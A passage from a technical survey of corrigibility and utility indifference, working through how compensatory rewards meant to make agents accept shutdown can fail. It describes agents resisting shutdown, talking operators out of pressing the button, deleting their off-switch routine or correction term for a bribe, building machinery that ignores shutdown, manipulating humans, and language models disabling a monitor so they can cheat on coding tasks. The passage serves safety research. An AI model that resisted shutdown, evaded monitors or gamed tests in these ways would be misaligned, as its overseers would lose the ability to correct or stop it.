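The probability of a press drops out of the agent's expected utility only when the correction is perfect, which makes e zero. If e is −0.5 and the agent can cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, it gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it will give up as much as 0.2 in utility to make that change. If e is +0.5, it will give up the same amount to raise the chance from 0.5 to 0.9.

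The fixed payoff c is the extreme case, with an error of c − E[U_N | no press; a]. If c is zero, the error is as large as the utility the agent expects from carrying on.

The more an agent can achieve by carrying on, the more accurate the estimate has to be, because a small percentage error can still be a large error. If a machine expects to sort a million letters and the estimate of this number is too low by 0.1 per cent, e is −1,000. Cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 is then worth 400 letters, so the machine will talk an operator out of pressing the button if it can do so in the time it takes to sort 50.

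The error may also differ between actions, and the agent then favours those for which the correction is too high. Suppose actions A and B from the earlier example, worth 10 and 8 under U_N, each have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a press. If the correction is exact for A but 6 too high for B, B is worth 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 11 to the agent, which chooses it over A. The error therefore makes the agent do its ordinary work badly even before anyone touches the button.

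Errors in the estimated values can distort the agent's choices even if they average zero. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 10, each with the same chance of a press, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the action with the largest overestimate, typically about 2.5, and would then gain from a press. Because the formula multiplies the error by the probability of a press, an agent choosing freely will favor actions whose values are overestimated and that also get it shut down.

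### Designer, agent or learned estimator

A designer who calculates the correction in advance is likely to make the largest errors. The designer has the definitions of U_N and U_S but not the agent's probabilities, and can hardly predict the plans of an agent that plans better than the designer does. Soares and colleagues note that the designer may not even know the expected U_N when building the agent.

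The agent has everything the formula requires, most of it from its own planning, so *Indifference and compensatory rewards* defines the compensatory reward by the agent's own valuation. The error e is the difference between this reward and what the agent expects. If both come from the same estimate, e is zero even when the estimate is very wrong about the world. However, the agent then sets its own compensation, and an agent that can change how it estimates can raise that reward.

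A third option is to train an estimator alongside the agent. As of 2026, nobody seems to have trained an agent with the full correction of Soares and colleagues. The closest recent work is *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025). An August 2026 revision extends it with language models.

Hudson gives the agent two versions of every action, one that refuses any update to its goal (including shutdown) and one that accepts it. Refusing costs nothing. The agent's reward for an action is the value, by its original goal, of the version that refuses, whichever version it picks. If it picks the version that accepts, it gets a small bonus δ as well:

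reward = Q(s, a_0) + δ if the agent accepts,

reward = Q(s, a_0) if it refuses.

Q(s, a_0) is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal after taking the action in state s and refusing any update. The agent receives this amount as soon as it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and doesn't care about anything that happens afterward.

Q(s, a_0) serves as the bonus in f(a1), since it is what the agent would have achieved without the update. No penalty is needed, because the agent ignores everything after the present payment, including the rewards of a new goal. Unlike an error e, the deliberately added bonus δ gives the agent no reason to provoke an update, because the agent collects δ for being willing to accept one, whether or not it arrives.

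For realistic problems, Hudson proposes estimating Q with a "critic", a second output of the agent's neural network that learns to predict reward. Hudson argues that the critic's predictions can reasonably count as the agent's beliefs because both outputs draw on the same information and processing. That is plausible, but sharing a network doesn't guarantee that the critic's predictions match the agent's beliefs, and any mismatch introduces an error into the correction term.

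The critic also has to learn what happens after a refusal, even though the agent is learning never to refuse. Hudson addresses this by letting the accepting version accept only some of the time during training. This serves the same purpose as the random gate in Armstrong's wire, which keeps it possible for the signal to fail. A critic rewarded for accuracy may also steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson suggests using two critics in a zero-sum contest, which would give them no incentive to favour one action over another.

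Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds, comparing it with an ordinary agent with a critic, agents given small or large extra rewards for being updated, and an agent hard-coded to accept updates. In one world, the agent had to cross tiles that might send a shutdown signal, some through an approved channel and some not. It could press buttons to disable the signals, and was supposed to disable only the unapproved one. Hudson's agent did this at a high rate, and the others almost never did.

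In the other, the agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking supervised unripe fruit triggered an update that stopped it from picking unripe fruit. Hudson's agent came closest to behaving as if there were no updates. The agent with large rewards for updates did nearly as well overall. Its typical mistake was to ignore ripe fruit next to it and go after supervised fruit to get itself updated, as the error formula predicts for a positive e.

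The test with language models is weaker evidence about the correction, because the prompt only described a goal, and nobody calculated a compensatory reward or trained the models on one. Three models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1 per cent, although they tried to cheat as often as before.

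Hudson expects the training to work even on a network that doesn't pursue a definite goal, since it always rewards accepting an update more than refusing it, and never reinforces giving something up to avoid one. If so, the method avoids the 2010 reader's worry about utility that nobody can separate from the rest of the system, because it acts on the training reward, which the designer can read, and relies on the agent's preferences changing to match it. We don't yet know whether they would in a large model.

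### When to measure the forgone value

Even with a good estimator, a designer must choose the moment from which to measure the agent's loss. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this choice matters a lot. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a design in which an AI system tries to serve a person's goals while unsure what they are. In theory, such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence about those goals. Carey asks what happens if the programmers have made a mistake.

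In Carey's game, the person's goals depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error and the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it values that action at 2 or 54 and the safe one at only 1. In 5 per cent of games the system is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the person's average. The other 95 per cent can't offset this loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

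Carey then puts an off switch on the risky path and hard-codes the system to obey it. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the system takes the risky path. This earns 1 from a sound system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty system can bypass the switch, it does, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a sound system then shuts itself down too and the game is worth nothing.

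Carey's last remedy is to compensate the system for shutting down by giving it whatever it expected to get when it reached the switch. If going around the switch is slightly worse for the system than the direct path, the faulty system goes to the switch and shuts down on command, so the person can earn 0.9 again. If going around is slightly better, perhaps because the system can use the switch's hardware for something else, the faulty system avoids the switch, and no instructions let the person earn a positive average.

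The favourable case is good evidence for Armstrong's claim about understanding. The faulty system's values are badly wrong and nobody has noticed, yet compensation still works because it is calculated from those same values. If a designer calculated the compensation from the intended values instead, it would be 104 too low when θ is 1, because the risky action is worth −50 by the intended function and 54 by the faulty one.

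Measuring the agent's loss when it reaches the switch leaves out anything it gave up to get there. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it stays away from the control room and 8 once it has walked in, because the walk takes time. If the designer calculates compensation on arrival, shutdown is worth 8, so the agent still gains 2 by staying away. If the designer calculates it from before the walk, shutdown is worth 10, but an agent already in the room expects only 8 from carrying on, so it wants somebody to press the button. A single reward for shutdown can't make the agent indifferent both to entering the room and to being shut down. The designer could give the agent 2 for walking in, whether or not anyone then presses the button, and 8 for shutting down, but that requires another estimate, with its own error.

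Soares and colleagues' correction measures the loss after the first action, so it has the same limitation. If bypassing the switch raises the expected U_N even slightly, the agent will bypass it.

Carey considers giving the system the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether, but objects that its options would then often be exactly equal, leaving it with no preferred action. If the person broke the ties, the system would defer to the person in every state where it could shut down, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved. Hudson's δ breaks one of these ties, between accepting an update and refusing it, without making the agent worse at its other work. It doesn't affect the choice of route. If taking the switch apart yields useful parts, the critic gives that action a higher value and Hudson's agent takes it. Hudson advises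 building the update channel so that disrupting it always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

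## Whether the agent keeps the correction and the off switch

Suppose a designer writes a shutdown routine into the code of a paperclip-making agent but leaves its goals alone. The agent will predict fewer paperclips in futures where the routine runs, so if it can modify itself, it will delete the routine and possibly hide the deletion. Arbital's article on utility indifference gives this as the reason for changing what the agent values. An agent that wants to shut down when someone presses the button should write the routine itself if the routine is missing.

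The correction term changes the agent's values, but that may not be enough to preserve the off switch. The agent could remove the correction from its utility function. It could also keep the correction but neglect the machinery that carries out a shutdown, or build new machinery that doesn't respond to the button. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs about safely interruptible agents don't help with either problem, because they assume the agent can't modify itself.

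### Filtering a utility function twice

In 2010, Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to replace its utility function u with another function u′ whenever it judged that pursuing u′ would serve u better. The corrected function u* would have to survive many such replacements.

Let F be the filter that turns u into u*. Armstrong notes that filtering u* again changes nothing, so F(u*) = u*. In history A, for example, the average utility was 2 with X and 10 without it, so F added 8 to the worlds with X. Both averages are now 10, so a second application adds 10 − 10 = 0. Conversely, if F leaves a utility function unchanged, that function's two averages must be equal in every class of worlds, so the function is indifferent to X.

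People can test any successor the AI proposes by running the filter F on the successor's utility function and checking whether the function changes. Armstrong thinks that if F sits in one place in the code and is easy to verify, an AI that starts with a filtered utility function would find it hard to adopt an unfiltered one while fooling its overseers.

He also says it "feels evident" that the AI will replace one filtered utility only with another. The equation F(u*) = u* doesn't establish this, because it doesn't specify which successor the AI would choose. A better argument is that the AI judges successors by u*. In history A, a successor with the original u would give up as much as 6.4 units of utility to cut the probability of X from 0.9 to 0.1. Judged by u*, that sacrifice achieves nothing, so the AI has a reason to keep the filter. The less utility the filter would save, the weaker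 this reason is. If the successor will never face a choice that depends on the probability of X, the AI loses nothing by dropping the filter, and it might do so just to make the program slightly shorter.

Armstrong's first caveat is that something else might make the filter a disadvantage. His example is another agent that swears to blow up any AI with a filtered utility. A less dramatic case would be a supplier that offers better terms to machines nobody can switch off halfway through a contract.

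His other caveat is that the AI might make changes that F doesn't detect. F alters only worlds in which someone makes the measurement. A successor could value defection more highly in worlds without a measurement and still pass the test. With the random gate in the shutdown wire, the measurement happens only if someone presses the button, so this successor would have a stronger motive to stop anyone from pressing it. Armstrong concludes that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent requires great care.

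### What it costs to delete the correction

Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar weakness in their corrective reward for a scheduled change of goal. The agent maximises R′ + C, where R′ is the new reward and C is the correction it receives just after the change. They say this arrangement isn't stable, because deleting C wouldn't change the agent's expected reward.

They don't prove that the agent is indifferent to deleting the correction term C, and this seems to be true only if the deletion comes just before the change. By then, C has no earlier choices left to influence, and after the change the agent will pursue R′ with or without C. Deletion therefore makes no difference to the agent if it judges its future by R′ + C.

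Deleting C earlier does have a cost. In the example with two plans, serving the old goal was worth 20 and preparing for the new one was worth 15. Without C, the agent would prepare for the new goal, because that raises R′ from 100 to 300. Its present self values that plan at 15, so deleting C would cost it 5. (An agent that cared only about the number it finally received would behave differently. It would delete C at once, since C is −80 for the first plan and −285 for the second.)

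Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′:

C = V*(R, h) − (1 − ε) × V(R′, π_A, h),

where ε is a small positive number. They expect this to make C more stable, and think the agent would probably still act as Theorem 17 describes.

With the original C, the agent had no incentive to ensure that it would pursue R′ well, because C cancelled whatever reward it expected from doing so. Now it keeps a fraction ε of that reward, so it would lose something by rewriting itself to pursue R′ less well. This seems to protect the pursuit of R′ more than C itself, since an agent that deleted C at the last moment and then maximised R′ would still lose nothing.

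The adjustment also weakens the correction. With ε at 0.01, serving the old goal is worth 20 + 1 = 21 and preparing for the new one is worth 15 + 3 = 18, so the agent still serves the old goal. With ε at 0.05, the plans are worth 25 and 30, so the agent prepares for the change. The agent's choice changes at 0.025. If operators decided whether to make the change, even an ε of 0.01 would give the agent a reason to influence them, since it would gain 1 from the change.

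In the car-factory simulations of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman tested whether an agent would keep its correction term. The reward function is part of the simulated world, so the agent's actions can alter it. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. When Holtman let the agent change how much it valued electric cars before people pressed the button, it avoided any change that would alter its behaviour and was indifferent to other changes.

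Holtman then offered the agent a bribe of extra petrol cars for replacing its correction function with zero. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, which were enough to outweigh its reason for keeping the correction. After accepting, it lobbied people to delay pressing the button, and built nine cars instead of ten in each step it spent lobbying.

A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the size of the bribe to 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that such a large penalty could make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely hazards, such as giant meteorites. The penalty also makes the agent easy to extort. If someone threatens to alter the function unless the agent hands over two cars, giving in reduces its reward by only 4, so it should give in if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 2,500 chance that the person will carry out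 the threat.

### Building machinery that ignores the button

An agent can keep its correction forever and still lose the ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to start a construction project and will write the software for its heavy machinery. The software can either halt the machinery safely when someone presses the shutdown button or ignore the button. U_S gives a very low value to machinery that keeps running after a press, but the safe software takes slightly longer to write.

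Suppose that the extra work costs 0.1 units of U_N, and that runaway machinery is worth −1,000 under U_S:

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S with a press | Correction f | Corrected utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the button | 100.1 | −1,000 | 1,100.1 | **100.1** |

The corrected agent writes the software that ignores the button, no matter how likely a press is. Without the correction, an agent that put the chance of a press at 10 per cent would value the safe software at 90 and the software that ignores the button at −9.91. It would write the safe software, but it would also have a reason to keep people away from the button.

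Theorem 6 of *Corrigibility* states the general result. Suppose one action yields g more U_N than another if nobody presses the button, but L less U_S if somebody does. The agent prefers the first action, no matter how small g is or how large L is.

To prove this, compare the two actions after a press. Choosing the first lowers the expected U_S by L. The correction term subtracts the expected U_S, so this raises the correction by L. It also adds the U_N expected without a press, which raises the correction by g. The total change is

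−L + L + g = g.

The first action is also better by g without a press, so the agent gains g by choosing it, whatever the probability of a press. This is a special case of Theorem 4, under which the agent maximises the expected value of U_N given no press.

The penalty term compensates the agent for the loss in U_S. It is meant to stop the agent from trying to get the button pressed, but it also removes the agent's incentive to make sure that shutdown would go well. If someone presses the button, the agent starts maximising U_S and tries to stop the machinery, which may no longer respond.

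Soares and colleagues think this problem will be harder to fix than the one with the coin and the arm, because the compensatory reward is central to how the correction works. An agent that exactly maximised U_N before the button was pressed would also write the unsafe software. Two of their five requirements are therefore in tension: the agent should build only helpers that obey shutdown commands, but otherwise it should maximise U_N. They leave open how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its off switch. They reject preserving it "at all costs", because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

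They also say that Armstrong's 2015 version of indifference avoids this failure, although it still makes the agent take bad gambles. They don't explain how, and Armstrong's formula for a change of goal suggests that it doesn't, because it also subtracts the value the agent expects under its new goal. Armstrong acknowledged in the same paper that such an agent neglects whatever it may value later, as it would if it built machinery that couldn't be stopped.

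### Recalculating the correction

An agent that acts for a long time has to keep recalculating its correction as its prospects change. Arbital's article describes the correction as an offset θ, equal to the maximum expected U_N minus the maximum expected U_S. (The article attributes this formula to Armstrong's 2010 report, but the formula in the report uses a single utility function and compares averages within each history.) Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argued that recalculating θ creates a dilemma.

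The agent could judge the future by its present θ. Suppose it expects 10 from U_N and 3 from U_S, so θ is 7, and continuing would be worth 100 if it won the lottery. After a win, its future self would raise θ to 97 and let people press the button. But by its present θ, a press would be worth only 10, so the agent wants its future self to resist. If it can modify itself, it has a reason to fix θ at 7 permanently. It would then have a fixed reward for shutdown, which would not keep the agent indifferent when its prospects changed.

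The agent can instead judge each future by the θ it will have then. It then agrees with its future selves, but it also expects θ to rise whenever it lowers its expected utility under U_S. It therefore behaves as if U_N were its whole utility function, and deletes its shutdown routine for even a slight gain in U_N. Soares and colleagues' correction works this way because they calculate f separately for each first action.

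Arbital's article concludes that nobody should put a minus sign in front of a utility function. An agent that maximises the result gains by reducing whatever comes after the sign. In the correction term, this gain exactly offsets the loss in U_S. The agent therefore has no reason to sabotage its shutdown for the sake of sabotage alone, but it will do so for a gain of 0.1 elsewhere.

### Conditions for obedience

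In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt treat indifference as an algorithm and ask when it produces an agent that people can control. The algorithm applies Soares and colleagues' correction to policies instead of single actions. It calculates the correction term f for each first policy, then chooses the policies with the highest corrected utility.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties. It is obedient, meaning that it and any helpers shut down whenever the human asks. It ensures vigilance, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them, given what they know. It is also cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the human with negative expected utility. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that any agent with all three properties gives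 the human an expected utility of at least zero.

Their Proposition 16 is about a weaker form of obedience, in which the agent obeys every request that could actually arise under its policy. It might still disobey a request that would never normally come, such as one from an operator who presses the button when nothing is wrong. The proposition says that the indifference algorithm produces an agent with this weaker obedience, as well as vigilance and caution, if four conditions hold:

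- any policy that begins by maximising U_N given no request leaves the human vigilant;
- after any such beginning, the agent can still obey;
- both a request and no request have nonzero probability under every policy;
- shutting down never leaves the human with negative expected utility, whatever the agent's policy.

The shutdown utility in the proposition is a penalty k for failing to shut down. Carey and Everitt's proof starts from the fact that a corrected agent begins by maximising U_N given no request. The first two conditions ensure that the human is vigilant and that the agent can obey, and the fourth ensures caution. The last step is to make k large enough that the agent never gains by disobeying. If the expected U_N never exceeds 10 in absolute value, and every disobedient policy has at least a 1 per cent chance of ignoring a request, a k above 2,000 is enough.

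The proposition depends mostly on its conditions. The second rules out the construction project by assumption, since an agent can't obey the button if its machinery ignores the button and it has no other way to stop the machinery. The proposition is still useful to a designer because it shows that indifference may be enough when the agent can't damage its own off switch during its normal work. A small device with a physical power switch might qualify, but an agent that writes software for other machines probably wouldn't.

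The first condition can fail even when the agent has no incentive to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a human is equally likely to want a system shut down or left running. If the system leaves the human alone, the human requests shutdown exactly when they want it. If the system manipulates the human, they may fail to request shutdown when they want it. If manipulation adds anything to the system's normal reward, the indifferent system manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction follows. The human's utility is −4 when they want shutdown but fail to request it, and the average over all cases is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had shut down.

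The system in this example is perfectly indifferent to the request. It manipulates the human because doing so increases its reward, and as a side effect the human doesn't make the request. Carey and Everitt's main example, a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it, could easily have this problem, since whatever keeps people talking may also stop them from ending the conversation.

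### Giving shutdown some weight

Carey and Everitt compare this algorithm with causal indifference, which grew out of the proposal by Olah and Taylor that uses the "do" operator. It chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(H = 1)] + E[U_S | do(H = 0)],

where H is 0 if the human requests shutdown and 1 otherwise.

U_S now counts before any request arrives, and no penalty term offsets a loss. For the construction project, the safe software scores 100 + 0 = 100 and the unsafe software scores 100.1 − 1,000 = −899.9, so the agent writes the safe software.

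Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference achieves full obedience under weaker conditions than ordinary indifference. It only requires that an obedient policy exist, whereas ordinary indifference requires the agent to be able to obey after any first policy it might choose. It also doesn't require every instruction to have a nonzero probability. But the proof still assumes that the agent is cautious and leaves the human vigilant, and the algorithm also fails in the example of the manipulated human. Before a request, the agent also no longer purely maximises U_N, which is a necessary change if it is to give up anything to keep its off switch.

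Holtman's reply to the problem raised by Soares and colleagues keeps the correction but adds a penalty to the normal reward. At each step, the agent loses 10,000 if an agent pursuing only the shutdown reward from that point would expect to earn less than a chosen minimum, which Holtman set at 5. The correction doesn't compensate for the penalty, because the penalty is part of the normal reward. In one simulation, the factory was going to lose the ability to build electric cars, which the agent would need after the button press. The agent with only the correction wouldn't give up even one car to prevent this, but the agent with the penalty did. In another, the agent with only the correction was indifferent to whether the controller of a second assembly line would obey a stop signal, while the agent with the penalty built only a controller that would. The penalty has no effect once the expected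 shutdown reward reaches the minimum, and it covers only harm that the shutdown reward measures. Holtman's shutdown reward counts finished cars, so neither agent had any reason to ensure that a helper building only petrol engines could be stopped.

Holtman claims that the resulting agent meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues. For helpers, the claim relies partly on the expectation that an advanced agent will prefer helpers it can stop and reassign, since its own subgoals may change. That is plausible, but an agent could build helpers that obey its own commands without having any reason to make them obey the people who can press the button.

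The proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to the agent's reward function, which rules out Armstrong's example of an agent that threatens AIs with filtered utilities, and that the agent's preferred action never alters its reward function. The proof therefore shows that the agent behaves well if it keeps its reward function, but in the simulations with bribes the agent sometimes doesn't keep it.

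Holtman blames part of the original problem on the model used by Soares and colleagues, which places the utility function outside the world, where the agent has nothing to protect. This is a fair point about whether an agent would preserve its utility function, but it doesn't resolve the construction machinery example, because Holtman's own corrected agent neglects its shutdown equipment without the extra penalty.

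Holtman also tried multiplying the correction by 0.9. In the construction project, a press is then worth 90 with the safe software and −9.91 with the unsafe software. With a 10 per cent chance of a press, the safe software is worth 99 overall and the unsafe software about 89.1, so the agent writes the safe software. But no press would be worth 100, so the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to prevent a press. Holtman's simulated agent behaved the same way. It built only a stoppable assembly line but also did a little lobbying.

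Hudson's 2025 method avoids the refund by leaving out the penalty term, but it doesn't make the agent look after its off switch. Under the agent's original goal, the unsafe software is worth 100.1 and the safe software is worth 100. The small bonus for accepting updates is the same for both, so the agent still prefers the unsafe software. Adding a penalty like Holtman's to the original goal could reverse this preference, since the method would count the penalty in full. The designer would still have to specify what counts as a working off switch and how much normal utility it is worth.
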